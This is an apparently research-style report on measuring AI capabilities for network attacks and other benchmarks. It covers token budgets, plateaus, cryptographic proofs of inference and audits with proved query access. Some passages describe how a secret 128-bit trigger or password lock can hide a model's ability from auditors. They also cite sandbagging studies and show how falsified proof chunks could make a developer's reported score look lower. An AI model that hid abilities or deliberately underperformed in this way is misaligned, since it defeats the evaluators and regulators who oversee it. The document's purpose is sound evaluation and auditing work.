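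If a is 1, a one-hour task might need a million tokens and a ten-hour task ten million. With a limit of 2.5 million, the model can make a full attempt at the one-hour task and have tokens left to fix mistakes, but it will fail the ten-hour task even if it has the ability to do it. The curve is then fitted only to failures for long tasks, so the estimated horizon is too short. UK AISI currently estimates that the 32-step company attack takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

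However, the token limit can't be the only obstacle, because then a budget twenty times larger should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, and the estimate rose only sevenfold. The models presumably fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

Horizon estimates are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that having only about 230 tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon for recent models. UK AISI had fewer tasks and also fitted a logistic curve, so its figure of 14 hours deserves similar caution. The sevenfold ratio is probably more reliable than either of the figures behind it, because both came from the same tasks and the same type of curve.

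Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 2 to 14 hours is above the 2-to-30-minute range, assuming that network attacks resemble the software tasks in this respect.

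### One procedure on many benchmarks

Extra computing may help unusually much with network attacks, because a model gets feedback on whether a command has worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested whether other kinds of task benefit in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold on five benchmarks, and added existing data from two sets of network-attack tests. Together, the seven sets of tests covered twelve models.

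The evaluators raised the token budgets, summarised the earlier part of a run whenever the run passed 130,000 tokens, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

For each of the five benchmarks, the table compares the largest budget in common use with the budget in the study. The last column gives each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

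| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
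| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rise almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores. Their average gain in the study was small because the usual budget was already large and the study raised it by little more than a third. UK AISI's July analysis starts from one million tokens instead of the usual budget, and reports a rise of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro with ten million. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's starting budget.

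Results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely around their averages, with a spread almost as large as the gain. The FrontierMath set also had only twelve problems, so one extra solution raises the score by more than eight percentage points.

A model's score can depend as much on how its tokens are divided among runs as on how many it has. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 41.7% when a model used five million tokens in one long run. Splitting the same number of tokens across ten shorter runs raised the rate to 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than three percentage points. A developer could therefore commit to a large token budget and still get a low score by dividing it badly.

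On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. On the mathematics and command-line benchmarks, this feedback made no significant difference to eventual success.

Some of these gains would be useless to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. An attacker who can see which attempt worked would still benefit from the extra attempts, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice would struggle to know which to follow.

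### What a plateau shows

To judge whether a model was still improving when the test stopped, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score with the full budget B, and g is the rate of improvement in points per tenfold increase in budget. When g is below one point, the study describes the remaining growth as weak. g was still above one point for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten models on a set of 71 short network-attack tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens barely raised their scores.

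HealthBench is good evidence that the elicitation gap from extra tokens can be very small. A model answering a medical question without tools has nothing to test its answer against, so thinking for longer may just produce the same advice in different words. Several other studies have found similar limits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that train other models. On school-level mathematics, the agents achieved about 90% of their improvement in the first half of their token budget. On a much harder mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The study concludes that the agents used extra tokens to refine their first strategy when they needed a different one.

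*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can package their abilities as cheap, reusable products. It repeated all 21 runs that had hit a five-million-token limit, this time letting them continue past it. Some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short for reasons other than the limit, and some had delivered poor work without ever reaching it. METR (2026) likewise expects that on most current tasks, an agent's score levels off sooner than a human's as spending rises.

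*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers repeated sampling, which means drawing independent answers and keeping the best, as a baseline for such curves. If one side draws ten answers and the other draws one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins with odds of ten to one. Those odds equal a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so repeated sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The study tested four agent systems on four benchmarks. All four systems kept improving with larger budgets, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined until long runs had no lasting advantage over repeated sampling. Beyond that point, starting again makes more sense than continuing, provided that someone can recognise the best answer.

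A plateau shows only that a particular model, in a particular scaffold, has stopped benefiting from one kind of extra effort, not that it has reached its highest attainable score. On HealthBench, a flat curve did not rule out a much higher score by another method. With the pass mark set at the median score, the share of cases in which a model passed rose from 50.1% with one long run to 78.4% with the best of ten shorter ones. Some of that gain is luck, since ten tries give ten chances to pass, and using this method would require someone able to pick out the good answer.

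Plateaus can also come from the test procedure. Between 92% and 100% of runs without feedback on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model was repeating itself, with part of the budget unspent. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have made better use of the remaining tokens. Turn limits, time limits and scaffolds that handle a full context badly can also flatten a curve. When a model already solves nearly every task, its curve is flat because the test has no harder tasks left.

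An evaluator who finds a plateau can worry less about attackers who run the same agent for longer, but still has to consider attackers who have better tools or divide the work differently.

### Why newer models gain more

Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. UK AISI's March study found the same pattern on network attacks. Earlier models tended to lose track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long runs, so extra tokens mostly prolonged a failure. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes can use those tokens to succeed.

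*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates three ways in which a newer model might improve. It might solve tasks that were out of reach before, succeed more consistently on tasks within its reach, or use fewer tokens. To exclude lucky guesses, the study counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Later models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. A larger budget therefore matters more for newer models mainly because they can do more with it. On several benchmarks, the new successes were concentrated among the harder tasks.

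On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting a budget into ten runs. Three of the newer models did slightly worse on FrontierMath that way than with one long run, probably because ten short runs cut off the long chains of work they had become good at. UK AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks. The elicitation method that worked best for last year's model may be a poor choice for this year's, and a margin based on the older model may be too small.

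A fixed token budget also distorts measurements of how fast models are improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI had estimated that time horizons for network attacks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the year before its July analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An agency that kept the smaller budget so that its results stayed comparable would have understated both the newest models' abilities and how fast those abilities were improving.

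The latest models in the July analysis scored higher with more than 100 million tokens than with 50 million. The analysis also cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not.

The tests are now a limitation. METR (2026) reported in January that its time-horizon suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities in AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure. When a model already scores near the maximum on a test, better elicitation can barely raise the score, so an evaluator could find a tiny elicitation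 gap there and a large one on harder work.

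## Whether a proof could establish a ceiling

Since a plateau rules out only one kind of extra effort, a developer might turn to cryptography and try to prove something about all procedures at once. Instead of a statement about the single procedure e₀, a ceiling needs one about a whole set of procedures, E, and a limit, t:

There are weights W such that H(W) = h and Score(W, e, r) ≤ t for every e in E.

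### From one procedure to many

If E is finite, a developer can prove this statement with existing methods. The developer commits to the list of procedures, runs the test with each one, and builds a circuit that compares every score with t. The result could be one short proof that reveals only h, t and the commitment to the list.

The obstacle to proving a ceiling is the amount of computation the developer must do. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many of these proof systems use to verify a very long sum. A ceiling can be written in this form because it is the claim that zero procedures in E score above t, and the number that do is a sum with one term per procedure. For 2ⁿ terms, the protocol takes n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a short polynomial. Doubling the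 size of E adds only one round for the verifier. But the developer, as the prover, has to go through all 2ⁿ terms to compute its first reply, and each term here is a complete test run.

The prover generally can't skip any procedure, because a single success above t refutes the ceiling and the skipped procedure might be the one that succeeds. The exceptions are cases where one fact covers many procedures at once. If every solution to an exercise takes at least forty commands and the token budget only has room for twenty, no prompt will produce a solution. For small networks, researchers can also track the largest and smallest value each neuron could take over a range of inputs. In a large language model, the ranges of neuron values tend to widen from layer to layer until they allow almost any output.

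Suppose E is a library of 1,000 elicitation strategies that a regulator has collected from published work. The scores come from a sample of exercises, so a ceiling on the strategies' true averages needs an allowance for sampling error that holds for all 1,000 at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a sufficient number of exercises:

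n = ln(N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here N is the number of strategies, and δ is the acceptable chance that at least one strategy's true average is more than ε above its measured score. With δ at 5% and ε at 10 percentage points, 1,000 strategies need about 500 exercises, compared with 150 for a single strategy. The developer would have to prove about 500,000 runs in total, which is expensive but possible.

Now let E contain every way of adding 20 tokens to a fixed prompt, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, of these. The formula requires only about 11,000 exercises, because n grows with the logarithm of N, and sumcheck would take 313 rounds. But a billion computers, each trying a billion additions per second, would need more than 10⁵⁸ times the age of the universe to try them all on a single exercise.

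A completed proof for the library would also cover only its 1,000 strategies. An attacker who combines those strategies two at a time has 499,500 pairs to try, and the proof covers none of them. A regulator can still use the best score in the library as a better lower bound on the attainable score.

### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

A developer can avoid the enumeration by proving a weaker claim. The developer commits to a program that generates prompts at random, for example by recombining known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The auditor then supplies the random numbers, and the developer proves the results for a few thousand of the generated prompts. Statistical certification treats each prompt drawn as an independent trial and gives a confidence bound on the success rate over the program's whole distribution of prompts.

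If none of n draws succeeds, the 95% upper bound p on the success rate is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 3,000 draws, p is about 0.1%. If that is the true rate, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from 3,000 failures. To bring that probability down to 5%, the developer would need about 584,000 draws without a success.

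These figures assume that the attacker draws prompts from the same distribution as the tester. A real attacker picks the prompts that seem most promising and changes them after each failure. If the distribution is uniform over the 20-token additions, a success rate of 0.1% would mean that about 10⁹¹ additions work, and the attacker needs only one.

Drawing a procedure at random from a distribution and running it is itself a procedure. Its average score is the average of μ(e) over the distribution, which can't exceed the attainable score if every procedure in the distribution fits the cost limit. A certificate over the distribution therefore puts an upper bound on the average score of one randomised procedure, which may be weak.

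### Forecasting rare behaviours

Counting successes throws away information, because a prompt that fails every time in a test may still have a small chance of working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer they can calculate it in one pass of the model, from the probability assigned to each token of the answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. If an attacker samples one output from each of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

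1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in how the highest probability, p_max, grows with the number of prompts:

−log p_max ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are positive constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10⁸ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, so the formula predicts 2 for 10,000 prompts and 1 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would work about one time in ten, even though a test with 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful output.

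Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their base models. They used another model to write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors of this size are tolerable if the alternative is to assume that an unseen behaviour never happens.

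A developer could prove the probabilities behind such a forecast, since they are outputs of the committed model, and could also prove that the curve was fitted correctly. The proof would not cover the assumption that the curve continues. Jones and colleagues tested that assumption over up to three orders of magnitude, with test prompts and later prompts drawn from the same source, and with attackers who do not adapt. The formula also contains no ceiling, because its right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the predicted probability rises towards 1. Taken literally, this means that some prompt will eventually work almost every time.

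The method also works better for short answers than for long tasks. A single pass of the model doesn't give the probability that an agent will break into a network after several hundred commands, so the tester would have to estimate it from repeated runs.

### Interactive proofs about learning

Theorists have found settings in which a verifier can check that nothing in a huge class does better. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff consider an untrusted prover that offers a hypothesis h, a rule for predicting labels from data. The prover has to convince a verifier that h is nearly the best rule in a class H:

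L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε, where the minimum is over all h′ in H

Here L is the error rate on new data. The verifier has either less data than it would need to find a good rule itself or a kind of data that is easier to obtain. The inequality is very close to the ceiling a regulator wants. If the rules were elicitation procedures and L were the failure rate on the exercises, it would mean that no procedure in the class beats the developer's best by more than ε. A red team needs the same kind of guarantee to justify its safety margin.

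A simple case shows how structure can make a ceiling provable. Any function that turns n yes-or-no inputs into +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of 2ⁿ parity functions, each of which records whether a particular subset of the inputs contains an odd number of yeses. The squares of the weights always add up to 1. If a prover lists a few weights whose squares add up to 0.95, no unlisted weight can be larger than √0.05, or about 0.22, so no unlisted parity function predicts more than about 61% of the outputs. The verifier can estimate the listed weights from random inputs and their outputs, without examining the other weights.

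Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for functions with few significant weights of this kind. The prover chooses which inputs to have labelled, while the verifier uses only random examples. They also describe one class of functions for which verification takes much less data than learning, and another for which it takes nearly as much.

Elicitation lacks the main constraint the protocol relies on. A model's success rates under different prompts don't have to add up to a fixed total, so knowing that a thousand prompts fail puts no limit on how well the next one works. The protocol also requires the class of procedures to be fixed in advance, but attackers keep inventing scaffolds. The idea could still apply to a family of procedures with a proven regularity, for example if someone showed that small changes in wording change a model's success rate only slightly. Nobody has shown this for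 a large language model, and jailbreaks suggest that it is false in general.

### What full proofs cost

A developer that accepts a finite library or a distribution of prompts still has to pay for every proof, though the cost has fallen quickly. The table lists full proofs, which cover the model's whole calculation. Its figures come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| System | Model and number of weights | Hardware | What the proofs cover | Proving time per token |
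|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | A whole generated sequence | 0.34–0.47 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | A whole generated sequence | 0.69–0.94 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | One request at a time | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s |
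| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Up to 16,384 tokens | 0.015–0.024 s |

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token after the 1,024-token window, although the model has to process the whole window to produce it. Sable checks every token of a reply, along with the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it uses a newer GPU. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

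Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would be enough to reconstruct a confidential model, so they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But a window of 1,024 tokens is far too short for an agent's work on a network attack.

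Both systems also quantize the model, which can lower its score before any proof begins. Sable's quantized Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) first applied a standard rounding method to the small model TinyLlama, which produced nonsense until they kept more precision in the values passed between layers. If they had proved a dangerous-capability score before that fix, the proof would have been valid, but the score would have been close to zero.

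### Sampled proofs

Some systems reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong's system splits it into chunks of about half a layer each. The developer commits to all the values passing between chunks, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. These always include the first and last chunks. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, proving all 47 chunks for an eight-token context took 1,256 seconds on CPUs, and proving seven took 277 seconds.

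They also completed a run with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, again with an eight-token context. Proving five of its 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds, in addition to roughly 13 hours for the whole-number calculation. The proof does not check the other 158 chunks.

If three chunks are drawn at random from the 161 that are not always included, a single false chunk has a 3/161 chance of being selected, or 1.9%. Sampling still works well against a developer that swaps in a different model, because nearly every chunk would then be wrong, but it works badly when only a few well-chosen chunks are false. Suppose a model solves 31 of 100 exercises, and the developer falsifies one chunk at a crucial step in 19 of those 31, so that the model appears to issue the wrong command and fail. If each falsified step faces its own draw of three chunks, the developer has a 70% chance of reporting a score of 12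 without being caught.

The draw must also come from outside the developer. If the developer can derive it from its own commitments, it can change a value, see which chunks are selected, and try again until none of the false ones are. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per try on GPT-2.

Other sampled methods have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves layers separately and warns that an audit of some layers can't detect tampering confined to the rest. The method in *TensorCommitments*, by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), adds less than 1% to the time needed to run the model, but the chance of catching a wrong output depends on which layers the verifier checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof with a Llama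 model of 7 billion weights. Its security rests partly on cryptography and partly on an assumption about how distinguishable those internal values are.

### Proving a 50-million-token run

Proving a run of 50 million tokens, the limit in UK AISI's March tests, would take one GPU about 14 days at Sable's rate for 16,384-token sequences, and cost about $840 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses. At zkLLM's rate, it would take 227 days, for a model less than half the size. If the developer split the run into 3,052 sequences and proved them in parallel afterward, with one GPU for each, Sable would take about seven minutes.

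However, an agent needs a context longer than 16,384 tokens. UK AISI's scaffold kept up to about 130,000 tokens in context, whereas Sable's GPU ran out of memory at 32,000. Each token also takes more work as the context grows, because attention relates it to earlier tokens. Solberg's timings imply that proving a token would take about four times as long in a 131,000-token context as in a 16,384-token one. With enough memory, the 50-million-token run would need about 62 GPU-days and cost $3,700. The cost would be lower if the token budget counts the same text again each time the scaffold resends it, since a proof can cover repeated text once. It would be higher for a model that uses more weights per token. These figures exclude proving that the simulated network behaved correctly.

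At the same prices, proving a ceiling over the library of 1,000 strategies would cost about $32,000 for half a million runs of 4,096 tokens each. Even at the 16,384-token rate, the cost would be about $17 million with two million tokens per run and about $420 million with 50 million. A developer could therefore afford to prove this ceiling only for short runs, where failure is least informative.

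There is also pressure to keep tests short for an ordinary proved score, but it is weaker. A developer that proved every run without raising its total spending would have to cut its token budget by a factor of 40 to 50. If each doubling of the budget added five to six points, as in UK AISI's hypothetical example, that cut would lower the score by roughly 30 points. Proving costs also favour scaffolds with short contexts, which are cheaper per token but may make the model lose track of its work. Proving 100 runs at $840 to $3,700 each would cost between $84,000 and $370,000. A university group might be unable to afford that, but the expense would not justify short tests at a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

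A regulator can reduce the pressure by asking for full proofs of a few runs. The developer carries out all 100 exercises with the large token budget and commits to the transcripts. The auditor then picks ten at random for proof. If the developer has falsified 19 transcripts, there is an 89% chance that the ten include at least one of them. Sampling chunks from every run would have caught the same falsification only 30% of the time. The ten proofs would cost between $8,400 and $37,000, and the developer would have no reason to shorten the other 90 runs.

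## What proved query access would add

A proved score covers whichever procedure the developer chose, and a developer that benefits from a low score has little reason to choose a demanding one. Proved query access lets an auditor choose instead. The auditor sends inputs one after another, and the developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

### How the protocol works

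An audit could run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. It also discloses what the auditor needs to write inputs and check proofs, such as the model's architecture and sampling rule.
2. The auditor sends an input, x₁, and a random number, r₁, for the sampling. The input can hold anything that fits, including instructions, worked examples or an error message from a tool.
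3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer, y₁, with a proof that weights with the published hash produce y₁ from x₁ and r₁.
4. The auditor checks the proof and stops the audit if it fails.
5. The auditor's scaffold acts on the answer. If y₁ is a command, the scaffold runs it on a simulated network and puts the result into the next input, x₂.
6. The two sides repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attempt ends. The auditor can then rewrite the prompts or the scaffold and start another attempt.

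Existing systems cover parts of this. In Wang's design, an auditor supplies an input and checks the returned answer against a published commitment. Liang and colleagues' design handles a batch of inputs, once the auditor has fixed what to measure and which results are acceptable. The scaffold can stay outside both designs because it runs on the auditor's computers.

That arrangement also requires less proof than a proved score does. The auditor runs the tools, the simulated network and the grading, so the developer only has to prove the model's answers. But other people then have to trust the auditor's account of those parts, or check it against the full record.

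### Which model to commit to

A public chatbot usually has more than one safeguard. The developer trains the main model to refuse harmful requests, and may add smaller models that filter inputs and outputs. A commitment to the main model's weights doesn't cover the filters. If a filter blocks a query before it reaches the main model, the main model produces no answer to prove.

The right variant depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to test what customers can get from the public service, the developer should also commit to the filters and prove the filters' decisions. An auditor testing what the model can do needs a variant without filters or refusal training, or many queries will be wasted on refusals.

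The variant without refusals has different weights from the released model, and so a different hash. A proof about its answers doesn't show that it is as capable as the released model. The developer could in principle prove that a stated course of training produced one from the other, but Liang and colleagues cite a time of about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with only 10 million weights. A faster check is to give both variants harmless programming problems and compare their scores. A large difference would be suspicious, although similar scores would not guarantee similar skill at network attacks.

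The developer sees every prompt, whichever variant it commits to, because it has to run the model on each one. Wang's proofs hide the weights from the auditor and can also hide a user's prompt from an outside auditor, but not from the developer.

### What the auditor gains

The main benefit is that someone who wants to find a high score controls the elicitation. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, a developer could stop at procedure A, which scored 12%. An auditor would read the failed attempts, notice that the model was losing track of its work or lacked a tool, and perhaps arrive at procedure B, which scored 31%. Both results are lower bounds on the attainable score, but B's is much more useful to a regulator.

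When an auditor tries many procedures, the best result is likely to be too high by luck, as it is when a developer publishes the best of many runs. The auditor should therefore choose a procedure using one set of exercises and measure it using another.

The commitment also ensures that every answer, including every failure, comes from the same weights. Without it, the developer could send the auditor's queries to a weaker model, or replace the model after worrying results on the first day.

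The auditor also sees the full text of each attempt, so it can check for cheating.

### Fresh tasks

Finally, the auditor can use tasks that the developer has never seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters in schemes for proving that a confidential model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data, but scored below 30% on new samples from the same source. The developer knew the audit data before committing, so the scheme failed even though the proofs were sound and nobody swapped the model.

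The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, on tables of personal data. Preliminary experiments suggested that neural networks have the same weakness. Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes and found at least six partly vulnerable, several of them because they allowed public test data. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the concern is the reverse, a model that fails the known exercises but solves new ones.

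Their remedy is to commit, then sample, then prove. The developer commits to the model, the auditor draws test data at random, and the developer proves the result on that data. Let t be the highest error rate that the auditor wants to allow, n the number of samples and δ a margin. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. Two mistakes are possible: rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most t, and accepting one whose true rate is above t + 2δ. The chance of either is at most:

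2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 samples and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is below 0.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

The same formula applies to success rates on network-attack exercises, but an auditor is unlikely to have 10,000 exercises. With 100 exercises and a 5% chance of each mistake, the margin is about 14 points. The auditor would also need to replace exercises that the developer has largely learned. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit that reuses such test data is unlikely to be secure, and building a new simulated network is much more work than drawing more rows from a table.

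Fresh sampling works because the auditor draws the tasks at random after the developer has fixed the model, so the sample average is close to the average over all tasks of that kind. But attackers look for the best elicitation procedure rather than drawing one at random. Fresh tasks therefore give an accurate estimate of μ(e₀), the average score under the auditor's procedure, but don't show how far that average is below S*(K), the attainable score.

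### A secret 128-bit string

An adaptive auditor can use each answer to look for a better procedure, rather than sampling procedures blindly. A thought experiment shows that this may not help at all.

Suppose a model solves 5% of network-attack exercises on ordinary inputs, but 60% when a particular place in the input holds the right 128-bit string, which fits in 32 characters. Someone at the developer chose the string by tossing coins and kept it secret. The auditor knows that such a string might exist and can send q queries, choosing each one based on all the earlier answers.

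Consider the inputs that the auditor would send if it never hit the right string. All the answers would come from the model's weak behaviour, which doesn't depend on what the string is. The auditor's full list of q inputs would therefore be the same for every string not on it. The auditor can succeed only if the secret string is on that list, which covers at most q of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The probability of success is therefore at most:

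q / 2¹²⁸

If the auditor makes some choices at random, the same argument applies to each way those choices could turn out.

With a trillion queries, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Even if the model checked a million candidate strings in each input, the probability would rise only to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The auditor would still measure a success rate of about 5%, even if the developer correctly proved every answer. The proofs would also hide the weights, where the auditor might otherwise look for signs of the lock.

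In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a more general version. If a randomly constructed trigger covers a fraction ε of possible inputs, m queries find it with probability at most mε, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier responses. When mε is small, the auditor will usually see exactly what it would see from a safe model.

Srivastava shows that cryptography can make a trigger rare in tests but common in ordinary use, although triggers that are rare in tests would usually be rare in use too. The people who deploy the model hold a secret, unknown to the evaluator, that lets them produce triggers whenever they like. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no evaluator with realistic computing power can reliably tell this model from a safe one. The result requires that the evaluator can't compute the function the model uses to recognise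 a trigger.

In the thought experiment, the danger depends on who has the string. Outsiders with only query access would have the same chance of finding it as the auditor, but an employee who knew the string, or a thief who stole it along with the weights, could use the ability immediately.

### Whether real models have such locks

Srivastava acknowledges that the results are about worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces such triggers. It would be very surprising if it did, because nothing in ordinary training would reward a model for hiding an ability behind one random string. If a model did have a 128-bit trigger, someone almost certainly put it there deliberately.

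Researchers have built weaker locks into real language models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that training a model to use one locked ability could also unlock others, even ones behind different passwords, so these locks were evidently less separate than the one in the thought experiment. But an imperfect lock can still defeat an auditor who only sends prompts, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found with models that deliberately underperformed.

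For a model with no deliberate lock, the auditor's chances depend on whether failed attempts contain clues. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) reviews how many queries an algorithm needs when it can learn about a problem only by trying possible solutions. At one extreme, every wrong string gets the same response, and the best strategy for finding a 128-bit string needs about 2¹²⁷ queries on average. Trying strings in random order does equally well, so adapting to earlier responses doesn't help.

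Now suppose each response gives the number of correct bits. The auditor can start with any string and change one bit at a time, keeping the changes that raise the count. This finds the answer within about 129 queries. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that n bits can take as few as a constant multiple of n/log n queries. The string is as long as in the first case, but wrong guesses now show the auditor which changes bring it closer to the answer.

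Elicitation usually falls between these extremes. An auditor testing a 32-step network attack can see that one scaffold gets the model to step 10 and another to step 16, before any scaffold completes the attack. Prompts with similar wording often get similar results, so an improvement to one may carry over to others. Many prompts may also work, which would make it easier to find one by chance.

Elicitation probabilities would give the auditor better clues, because they distinguish between prompts that all nearly always fail. Liang and colleagues' protocol can prove these probabilities because it proves a model's loss on text the auditor supplies. The auditor could supply the correct command for a difficult step and look for prompts that make it more likely, but would find no such clues in a model with the 128-bit lock.

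Even with helpful clues, the auditor may reach a scaffold that no small change improves, while a completely different design would score much higher.

### Auditing high-capacity models

The same problem appears in research on auditing simpler models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study an auditor who checks whether an online platform treats two groups equally. The model makes yes-or-no decisions, and the auditor measures the rate of yeses in one group minus the rate in the other, which can range from −1 to 1.

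The platform tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the auditor's queries. After the audit, it may switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor therefore wants to know how far apart the differences could be for models that fit the answers. If the type is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the width of this range is:

2 − (a + b)

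Here a and b are the fractions of the two groups that the auditor has queried. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the width is 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the audit has ruled out only a tenth of the range. The width depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which ones, so no strategy, adaptive or not, beats random sampling.

A similar limit applies to models that can fit any reasonably small set of answers while remaining accurate elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues found in experiments on three datasets that more flexible models left more room for manipulation. On two of them, the width came close to its maximum of 2 for the most flexible models, even though the auditor had queried 10% of the data.

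With a commitment, the auditor no longer has to assume that the platform can switch models after the audit. The theorem also assumes that the platform's answers come from its model and stay the same if the auditor repeats a question. Proofs let the auditor check this. The difference between the two groups is then a fixed average that the auditor can estimate from a random sample.

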